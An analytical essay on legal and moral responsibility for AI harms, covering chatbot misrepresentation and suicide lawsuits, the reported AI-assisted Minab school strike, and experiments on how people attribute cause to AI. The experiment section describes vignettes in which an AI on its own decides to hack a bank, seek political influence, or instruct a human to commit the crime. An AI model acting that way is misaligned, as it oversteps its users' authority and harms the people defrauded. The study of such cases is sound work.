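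British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that someone carelessly made a false statement and that another person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price without the chatbot's answer, so the answer passed the but-for test.

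Air Canada's argument that the customer could have checked was stronger than Google's, because the linked page did contradict the chatbot and reading it would have taken a minute. The tribunal still rejected the argument because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. That reasoning would have been weaker if the chat window had stated that only the fares page was binding. Such a notice would have told the customer what to check and where, and might have made relying on the chatbot unreasonable.

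### The mushroom guidebook

Older American law is much more lenient toward those who supply wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The federal appeals court for the western states assumed that the book had misled them and still ruled for Putnam.

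The court held that product liability, which can apply even when a maker wasn't careless, covers physical things but not the ideas in a book. It feared that such liability would discourage people from sharing what they know. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. The readers also argued that Putnam should at least have warned them. The court answered that a publisher would have to investigate a book to know which warnings it needed. It also found a general notice that nobody had checked the text unnecessary, because publishers don't guarantee accuracy. The lack of a disclaimer therefore made no difference in *Winter*, though it counted against Google in Munich.

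There is a good case for treating an AI answer like the book. Both consist of words and ideas, and no company could have people verify millions of answers a day. If a company had to pay for every error, it might refuse to discuss mushrooms, medicines or the law, and people would lose the good answers too.

But Putnam was passing on an author's work, and the ruling did not protect the author. An AI answer has no author in that sense, so if the company counts only as a publisher, the injured person may have nobody to sue. A book also reaches thousands of readers, including experts who may spot an error and report it. An AI answer about the mushroom in someone's photograph may be read only by the person who asked, and she asked because she couldn't identify it herself.

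The court in *Winter* distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. An app sold to identify mushrooms seems closer to the compass, while a general chatbot explaining the history of mushroom picking seems closer to the book.

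Reliability claims also matter here because the court accepted that a publisher could choose to take on a duty to check. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI company that advertises its answers as accurate or verified has likewise given people a reason to rely on them, and has a weaker claim to a publisher's freedom from any duty to check.

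### Making the deployer answer for its AI

*AI and Liability* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes the simpler rule that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of the person or organization that deploys it. A company is liable for the mistakes of the writers it hires and has to honor contracts that its staff sign in its name. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software.

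The essay cites *Moffatt* in support and quotes Air Canada as arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". But those words are the tribunal's description of what the airline's position amounted to, a suggestion the tribunal called remarkable. Schneier also calculates that an error rate of about 10% on more than five trillion searches a year would mean 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The real number is lower because not every search produces an AI Overview, but even a small fraction of those errors would include many false accusations.

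Comparing an AI to an employee doesn't settle whether the company is liable for the AI's mistakes. *Winter* suggests that an American publisher that hires people to write about mushrooms is not automatically liable for their mistakes. The injured person usually has to show that someone was careless and that the law imposed a duty to be careful. Even if an AI's statement counts as the company's own, a court still has to decide how much care the company should have taken, which a 9% error rate doesn't establish. The Munich court could skip that question only because an injunction doesn't require fault.

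Agency law also protects companies from promises that no reasonable customer would believe. In December 2023, a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He knew the dealer hadn't authorized the sale, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt what the airline's chatbot said. The rule that Schneier and Sanders propose can handle both cases if it keeps the limits that apply to human agents.

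Grünecker objects more broadly that providers may restrict their systems too much if every output counts as their own statement. The firm prefers "managed responsibility", in which providers keep track of sources, investigate complaints and correct errors. It notes that a European code of practice on AI-generated content does not treat providers as having written everything their models produce. LG München I left some room for this approach by suggesting that the duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. Such a duty could work fairly well for a false accusation that keeps reappearing for weeks, but it would not help someone harmed before anyone complains, such as a person who has already eaten a misidentified mushroom.

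Another difficulty is that the company deploying an AI often bought it from someone else. In one of Schneier and Sanders's examples, a restaurant review site uses AI summaries. Under their rule, a restaurant that lost customers over a false summary could sue the site, although perhaps only the model's developer could fix the fault. The site would then need a contract that let it recover the money from the developer. That is a burden for a small company, but the restaurant would have even more trouble working out whose model produced the summary. Their rule is a good way to decide whose statement the summary was, but how the site and the developer divide the cost would still depend on their contract or other law.

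### Suicides after long chatbot conversations

Each of the cases so far depends on a particular false statement. The parents of two teenagers who died by suicide claim instead that months of conversation with a chatbot damaged their children's state of mind. Their claim raises the question of whether suicide is an intervening act.

American courts traditionally held that a defendant's negligence was not the legal cause of a later suicide. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger was injured in a train collision that left his mind disordered, and he took his own life some months later. The Supreme Court held that the railroad's negligence was not the legal cause of his death. Later courts have made several exceptions. A defendant can be liable if its wrongdoing caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, or if it had a duty to protect the person,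 as a hospital does for a patient in its care. In California, under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can also be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

Many courts now also ask whether suicide was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a hospital should watch a patient because he may harm himself, it can hardly argue that his doing so was an unrelated event. The families' claims against chatbot companies depend largely on this reasoning.

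Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, and Garcia sued Google over its part in the technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the app's design had made her son dependent on it and that the danger to minors was foreseeable. The app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. But her complaint alleged that characters presented themselves as real people, including therapists, which would contradict the notice.

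In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it, which matches the distinction made in *Winter*. She also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She did not decide whether the app had contributed to the death, because a judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the question.

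In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT for the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They argue that its design, including its memory of earlier conversations and its tendency to agree with users, made Adam more dependent on it and drew him away from people who could have helped. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, which is relevant to whether the company could have foreseen the danger.

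OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Long conversations may pose the same problem for ChatGPT that storms did for the flood adviser, and some of the people who talk to it for hours may be in serious distress.

In its formal response in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, under which minors need a parent's consent and users are not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

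The earlier history is OpenAI's best argument on causation, because it makes it harder to prove that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, since a harmful influence can most affect people who are already at risk. The 100 referrals show that the safeguard often operated, but also that the system had detected signs of danger. Their effect depends on what else the conversations contained. The warning about sources of truth seems largely irrelevant, because it concerns factual errors, which a user can look up, while the Raines' complaint is mostly about emotional dependence. A teenager in crisis is also less able to judge whether a conversation is harming him.

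One legal obstacle for the Raines is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. A chatbot company could argue that it had even less responsibility than the counselors did. The Raines rely mainly on a different duty, a manufacturer's duty to design its product safely. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. The new allegation could strengthen a claim for punitive damages, but it doesn't clearly fit the exception in *Tate*, because a company can weaken a safeguard on purpose without meaning to distress anyone.

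The case was still pending at the start of 2026. If it reaches a jury, the jurors will have a written record of the conversations, which is far more than courts usually have as evidence of how one person influenced another. The record can show what Adam read and when, but the jurors will still have to judge what he would have done without the conversations.

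## The Minab school strike: an AI-recommended target approved by people

The United States fired missiles at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. According to press reports, a military AI system recommended the site and people approved it. No public record comparable to the chat logs in *Raine v. OpenAI* shows how the strike came about. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), so most public accounts of the cause rely on unnamed officials.

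### The strike and the death toll

The US and Israel began their attack on Iran at about ten on a Saturday morning. Saturday is a working day in Iran, and doc.surf's encyclopedia-style article *2026 Minab school attack* notes that Iranians usually send their children to school at that time. At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and the pharmacy next to it, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war.

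Counts of the dead differ slightly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. It also reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children, fifteen of them six years old. Airwars recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Some accounts give higher figures, including *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which puts the toll at over 170. Airwars' figure is the easiest to check because the group publishes the victims' names.

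In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that these included Tomahawk missile strikes on the school, which the mission described as clearly identifiable. The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). They could not enter Iran. Their full report, which also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, draws on interviews with 73 witnesses and on satellite images, photographs and video, according to the mission's chair in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much weaker standard than a criminal court would require, and the finding is about the US as a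 state, so it doesn't establish any individual's guilt.

### What officials have confirmed

The missiles were almost certainly American. As Shalev points out, no other country in this war fires Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, according to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). Within two weeks of the strike, Ali and Stewart (2026) reported for Reuters that US forces were probably responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. According to Airwars, the US described the intended target as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. As of June, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians.

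There is also good evidence that the military used AI to plan the campaign. Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The software, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text on a single display so that staff can choose targets faster.

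Maven's part in this strike is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says the Pentagon's investigators found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed. O'Connor describes media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These accounts agree, but they may all come from the same few officials, some of whom could have reasons to blame the software or whoever maintained the database.

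Sources also differ on which AI was involved. Early reports blamed Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military had used within Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, still lists both Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated. "AI recommended the school" could mean that image-recognition software picked out the building, that Maven retrieved an old database entry and put it on a list, or that a language model summarized the file. Reports of an outdated record best fit the second possibility.

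### Removing one link at a time

The reported chain of events begins with a US Defense Intelligence Agency database that still classed the building as military after it had become a school, according to Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. The building had once belonged to a military compound. By 2016 the compound's four guard posts were gone, and the school had a website and years of online presence, according to doc.surf. Planners reportedly worked from old imagery, and Maven listed the site as a target. Staff reportedly trusted the list and did not consult the military's specialists in preventing civilian harm. A person then approved the target, and a crew launched the missiles.

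Applying the but-for test means changing one link and leaving the others alone:

| Reported link | Change | Would the strike still have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Database classed the building as military | Someone corrects the entry | Probably not |
| Planners had old imagery | The file contains recent images | Perhaps, if nobody studied them |
| Maven listed the site | People compile the list by hand | Unknown |
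| Staff trusted the list | Someone researches the site independently | Probably not |
| Staff did not consult specialists | Specialists review the site | Less likely |
| An officer approved the target | The officer refuses | No |
| A crew launched the missiles | The crew does not launch | No |

People certainly approved and launched the strike, but this is the least informative part of the chain of events. Every deliberate strike needs someone to approve it and someone to fire, whether the intelligence behind it is good or bad.

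Old imagery and trusting staff are hard to separate as causes of the error. Recent pictures are no use if nobody looks at them, and a careful analyst with pictures from before 2016 might have seen guard posts and concluded that the database was right, making the error look better supported. Searching for the place by name would probably have worked better, since the school's website didn't depend on the military's files.

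Leaving out the specialists raises the same problem as the life preserver missing from the tug. To show that their absence caused the deaths, one would need to show that they would have reviewed this site among a thousand others, recognized the school and persuaded someone to remove it from the target list.

Maven's listing is the hardest to assess. If staff chose the site because Maven listed it, the listing was a cause under the sufficient-set test, even if a human planner would have made the same mistake. But the military may have chosen the site before anyone consulted Maven. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years, which led to speculation that they had marked this location when it was still part of the compound. If an old plan included the site and Maven only displayed that plan, the listing resembles the flood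 adviser's recommendation that arrived after the operator had decided.

### A wrong record, or too little time

Maven could have contributed by passing on a wrong record. A person copying targets from the same database could have done that too, and on this account the main failure was not keeping the database up to date. Maven could also have contributed by speeding up the work so much that checks were skipped. O'Connor reports that, with Maven's help, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

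Software that speeds up target selection could lead to many more attacks on wrong sites even if it adds no errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that one database entry in a hundred is out of date. Planners working by hand list 100 targets a day, one of which is wrong, and catch nine in ten of these errors. They then attack a wrong site about once every ten days. With software, the same staff list 1,000 targets a day, ten of which are wrong, and have a tenth of the time to check each. If they now catch only half of the errors, they attack five wrong sites a day. That is fifty times as many, because the list is ten times as long and they miss five times the share of errors.

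Even if people would have made the same mistake from the same database, the speed of the process may have mattered. A slower process might have caught the error, or might not have reached a disused compound in Minab on the first morning of the war, when the children were in class. But if planners had considered this site a top priority for years, they would probably have struck it on the first day even with a slower process.

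The military should have records that could show which of these accounts is right. The target's file would show who first proposed the site, when, and from which source. If an analyst had proposed it years before the military used Maven for such work, the case that Maven selected it would be much weaker. Maven's logs, if they are detailed enough, would show whether reviewers could see the age of the entry and the images, and how long each reviewer had the file open. The Pentagon could compare that time with the time staff spent on each target in earlier campaigns, and compare how many outdated entries reviewers caught then and now. If the reported "ignored warnings" mean that someone identified the school and a superior overruled them, lack of time for checking was probably not the main problem.

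Researchers could also run an experiment in which experienced planners review a set of target files that includes several outdated ones like Minab's. One group would get Maven's list and as much time as planners had in February. A second would get the same files without Maven, and as much time as planners had in earlier wars. Two more groups, one with only the software changed and one with only the time changed, would separate the effect of automation bias from that of haste.

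People can make this kind of mistake without modern AI. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter jet. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computerized combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The crew misread correct data under stress, whereas at Minab the data were reportedly wrong and people accepted them. The crew also had only minutes to decide about a plane they thought was attacking, while the US chose the day, the hour and the number of targets for its opening attack on Iran. The 1988 case therefore can't show whether AI contributed to the Minab strike.

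### Speed, accuracy and fewer civilian deaths

Most public claims about AI in this war came from the buyer, the US military. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. Less than two weeks into the war, Cooper said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Supporters of AI targeting also say it is more accurate and spares civilians.

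The claim about speed is well supported. Targets struck reached 13,000 within a month, or more than 400 a day. But speed is an advantage only if the targets are right. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that military staff have "exceedingly small" windows of time to review targets, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work.

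Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In the same data, its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures may understate what Maven could do by 2026. They also measure only how well Maven recognizes objects in images, such as telling a truck from a tank. At Minab there was a building at the target coordinates, and the reported mistake was about who used it, so even perfect image recognition would not have corrected the database.

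An earlier case shows the same limit. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, recounts the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor, the men inside were farm laborers on their way home. The attack killed two of them and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but gave no information about whether the people in it were a threat. Better detection can therefore put more civilians in danger if the military doesn't also get better at identifying the people it finds.

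Shabibi's main evidence on civilian deaths comes from Somalia. The military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased when Maven arrived and that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate.

This comparison over time can't isolate the effect of the software. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with strikes that didn't. Earlier in 2017, Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent. If strikes rise from 20 to 60 a year and civilian deaths rise from 10 to 30, deaths have tripled even though each strike is as dangerous as before. Maven may have helped make the increase in strikes possible, but so may the new rules. The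 analysis is weak evidence that AI made strikes more dangerous, but much better evidence that the military hasn't justified the claim that AI made them safer. The military has the classified data needed to test that claim.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what staff already do. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and adds that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can easily compare thousands of database entries with recent images and public websites, which is tedious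 for people. But this will only help if the verification system uses different sources from the targeting system, because checking against the same database would confirm the same mistake.

### Is there a responsibility gap at Minab?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behavior. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. In that case, he argued, neither is responsible, and the machine can't be either.

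Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a person did it, and considered who could be held responsible. The programmers could not foresee what it would do. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose whom it attacked. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

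Part of his argument depends on what the maker told the buyer. He thought that if the designers disclosed that the weapon might sometimes attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to the officer who sends it into battle anyway. It seems to follow that a maker that overstated a weapon's reliability would keep some of the responsibility, because the officer didn't know how large the risk was.

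Neither argument fits Minab very well. Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act on their own, whereas Maven reportedly made a recommendation that people approved. The reported fault was an out-of-date database, a problem intelligence officers know about and one that has little to do with unpredictable learning. The arguments would have more force if a learned model had ranked the site highly for reasons nobody could reconstruct, but there are no reports of this.

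Minab looks more like what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. An official who should have updated a database, an analyst who supplied an old image, an engineer who designed a display and an officer under time pressure may each have made a small mistake. None of those mistakes seems serious enough to blame one person for more than 150 deaths. This problem is much older than AI, but software that connects more people's work more quickly probably makes it worse.

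Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that responsibility takes several forms. An act can reflect on someone's character, someone can owe an explanation for it, or someone can deserve a sanction. If one form is missing, another may still apply. Even if no officer deserves punishment for Minab, the Pentagon can explain why it attacked the building. It has not done so, and Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, but this silence does not mean that nobody could answer.

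In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they arise and why they would matter. If the US paid compensation, published its findings and fixed its procedures, and no individual turned out to be blameworthy, it isn't obvious what would still be wrong. One answer comes from John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which argues that people want to punish someone after a terrible harm and may pick a scapegoat if they find no one suitable to punish. The officer who approved the strike is at real risk of becoming that scapegoat, a position known as a moral crumple zone.

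Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons with other engineered products in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). A person or institution decides how often a bridge or a weapon may fail, and is responsible for whether that tolerance is fair and whether the product meets it. This is the most useful approach to Minab. Either someone set limits on how old a database entry could be before staff had to recheck it and how much time they would have, or nobody did. If nobody did, attacking 1,000 targets in a day without such limits would be a serious failure by the people in charge. On what is publicly known, then, responsibility for Minab is hard to assign mainly because evidence is missing.

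### When the person who approves can't check

At a conference in October, David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. The Pentagon had published nothing to confirm this. But he is very likely right, and if so, that person's approval was a cause of the strike.

The officer's approval does not necessarily break the causal link between the strike and what came before it. If he thought he was approving an attack on a military building, then, like the operator at the dam, he did not know the most important fact, so his approval may not count as an intervening act.

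How much blame he deserves depends on what he knew. If the screen presented the entry as certain and gave no sign of its age, he may have had no reason to think it needed checking. More of the blame would then belong to whoever designed the display and decided how to use it. If he knew that he had no time to check and approved the target anyway, both he and the superiors who gave him no time took a risk with other people's lives. It would also matter whether he risked discipline for delaying the strike, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did for departing from its algorithm.

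In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter standard than a human's final approval. The system as a whole must respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons, such as whether a building is full of children. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. By this standard, an officer who only clicks "approve" exercises no meaningful control. A slower process with a well-informed reviewer could pass, even if software did most of the work.

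The laws of war also require more than approval. The main treaty rule is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The US has not ratified that treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says the failure to take precautions was so apparent, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least accept the risk.

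The US chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day, which weakens the defense that nobody could feasibly have checked them more closely in that time. Hitting many targets at once has a military purpose, because air defenses and missile launchers that survive the first hour can move or fire back. That reason is much weaker for a fixed building at a compound that, according to Minab's mayor, had been closed for about 15 years. The US says it was attacking a Revolutionary Guard base, which conflicts with the mayor's account, but even an active base would not explain why the US couldn't wait to check this building more closely.

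Governments still tend to describe the safeguard as having a person involved. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If Petraeus is right, the Minab strike would have complied with Bessent's version, because a human was involved. A rule that might have prevented the strike would have to specify what the person must be able to see, how much time they must have and what they must check.

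### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The US applied an early version to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom it executed in 1946 for failing to control his troops in the Philippines. In the modern version, set out in the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to show that:

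- the subordinates committed a crime while under the commander's effective control;
- the commander knew about it, or should have known;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have it investigated and punished;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The doctrine can't treat Maven as a subordinate because software can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would first need to show that a person did. If every staff member made an honest mistake, there is no crime for a commander to be responsible for. The UN mission's finding of recklessness therefore matters, but courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for this kind of war crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the US nor Iran has joined it.

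Reliability figures are relevant to the requirement that a commander "should have known." A commander who had seen tests showing that Maven misidentified many objects could hardly claim to have had no warning about that weakness, while one who had seen only impressive figures would have a better defense. But object-recognition figures provide little evidence about outdated records. For Minab, the more damaging evidence would be an audit showing how many entries in the target database were years old, or a staff member's complaint that there was no time to check them.

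A commander can also be responsible for his own decisions, even without proof that a subordinate committed a crime. If a senior officer ordered staff to approve targets too fast to check them, that order is part of the causal chain, and a court or disciplinary board could judge it directly.

The American record suggests that the people involved are more likely to be disciplined than prosecuted. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because those involved hadn't known they were hitting a hospital. It published a redacted version of its investigation within seven months, whereas the Pentagon had published no findings on Minab almost nine months after the strike.

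## Experiments on whom people call the cause, the human or the AI

The Pentagon has not yet published its findings on Minab, so most people know about the strike only from press reports, some of which attribute it to AI and others to out-of-date intelligence. A disaster has many contributing causes, but a headline can name only one or two. Accident inquiries and juries also narrow the list, as the NTSB did when it named a probable cause for Elaine Herzberg's death. People usually choose by common sense rather than by a formal test of causation. Psychologists call this choice causal selection, and it partly determines whether an event becomes known as an AI catastrophe.

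### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American adults. Each participant read a short story in which a man, Henry Brown, and a widely used AI system both play a part in hacking hundreds of bank accounts, costing millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI each caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how far each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one, which amounts to the but-for question.

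In the scenario for Study 1, Henry asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 as a cause and Henry 42.2. For blame, they rated the AI 78.4 and Henry 45.0. They thought the loss would have been fairly unlikely without Henry (38 out of 100) and very unlikely without the AI (16).

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided, with about 160 people each reading one of three versions. When Henry ordered the AI to hack the bank, participants rated him 82 as a cause and the AI 62. When he asked only for money, they rated the AI 80 and him 51. In the third version, Henry made no request but mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI set out to gain influence and hacked the bank to pay for it. The ratings were close to those in the second version, at 78 for the AI and 48 for Henry.

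People disagreed sharply about Henry. His average rating of 48 seems high for a man who only talked about his plans, but the standard deviation was 34 points, compared with 29 if the answers had been spread evenly over the whole scale. Many people must therefore have rated him near one end or the other.

### When the AI instructs and the human acts

Study 3 comes closest to advice because it swaps the roles, so that the AI tells the human what to do. Its 160 participants read one of two versions. In one, the AI told Henry to get money by hacking the bank, and he did so. Participants rated Henry 84 as a cause and the AI 56. In the other, the AI told him only to "generate money quickly" and the hacking was his own idea. The ratings were 93 for Henry and 27 for the AI.

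Henry, the person who gave the same instructions in Study 2, scored much higher as a cause than the AI did here. He scored 82 for ordering the hacking, compared with 56 for the AI, and 51 for the vague request, compared with 27. People seem to regard an AI as a weaker cause than a person who does the same thing.

When the AI ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without Henry (29) and without the AI (31), but they rated Henry 28 points higher as a cause. Their ratings of cause therefore did not come from the but-for test, and someone who says "Henry caused it" may still believe that the AI was just as necessary.

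The flood adviser recommended a specific act, so it resembles the AI that ordered the hacking more than the one that asked vaguely for money. But Henry knew he was committing a crime, while the dam operator didn't know that shut gates were dangerous. People might see an AI as more of a cause when it misleads its user. On the other hand, the AI that ordered the hacking was "rogue" and wanted money for its own political campaign. A flood adviser that is simply wrong has no such motive, so people might see it as less of a cause.

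### Adding the developer and dividing the AI

Study 4 added the AI's developer. In one version, Henry orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors even though tests showed it could plan attacks on banks. In the other, Henry asks only for money, and the developer had skimped on safety tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role at about 80 in both versions, although the developer was the furthest from the loss.

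In the second version, Henry also left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, even though the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. That expectation resembles a warning to check the output, but it did little to protect the developer from blame. The developer's average blame was 82, compared with 36 for Henry. A warning might better protect a company that had tested its product properly.

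Study 5 described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The table gives the average causal ratings in all five studies.

| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack (Study 1) | 42 | 80 | – |
| The same, with Henry's political campaign mentioned (Study 2) | 51 | 80 | – |
| Henry orders the hacking (Study 2) | 82 | 62 | – |
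| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking (Study 2) | 48 | 78 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, Henry does it (Study 3) | 84 | 56 | – |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack (Study 3) | 93 | 27 | – |
| Henry orders the hacking, developer ignored test results (Study 4) | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Henry asks for money, developer skimped on tests (Study 4) | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Henry orders the hacking, AI in two parts (Study 5) | 89 | 52 (model), 57 (tool) | – |
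| Henry asks for money, AI in two parts (Study 5) | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | – |

Carro and Lagnado compare the later studies with Study 2 and conclude that a user seems less of a cause once a developer enters the story or the AI has two parts. But the Study 2 story mentions the political campaign of Henry, the user, and the later ones don't. Study 1 is a better baseline because it also leaves out the campaign. Henry's rating there was 42, so the drop to 38 with a developer is small. The drop to 25 with a two-part AI is still large, although the participants came from separately recruited groups. If that effect is real, an inquiry that lists an AI system's components could make the system's users seem less of a cause without finding anything new about what they did.

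### Why people pick one cause over another

Psychologists have several explanations for such choices, and each fits only some of these results. People often pick whatever came closest to the outcome, which would explain Study 1, where the AI acts last. But people rated Henry higher when he ordered the hacking, even though the AI also acts last in that case.

A better explanation is that people call whoever broke a norm the cause, which is also the idea behind Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by how normal they are. Hacking a bank and skimping on safety tests break norms, while asking for money doesn't. But when one party orders a crime and the other commits it, both break a norm, and people still rated the human as more of a cause in either role.

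Intention matters too. In the stories with only Henry and the AI, whenever just one of them chose to do something criminal, that one got the higher rating. The developer doesn't fit this pattern, since it never meant to rob anyone.

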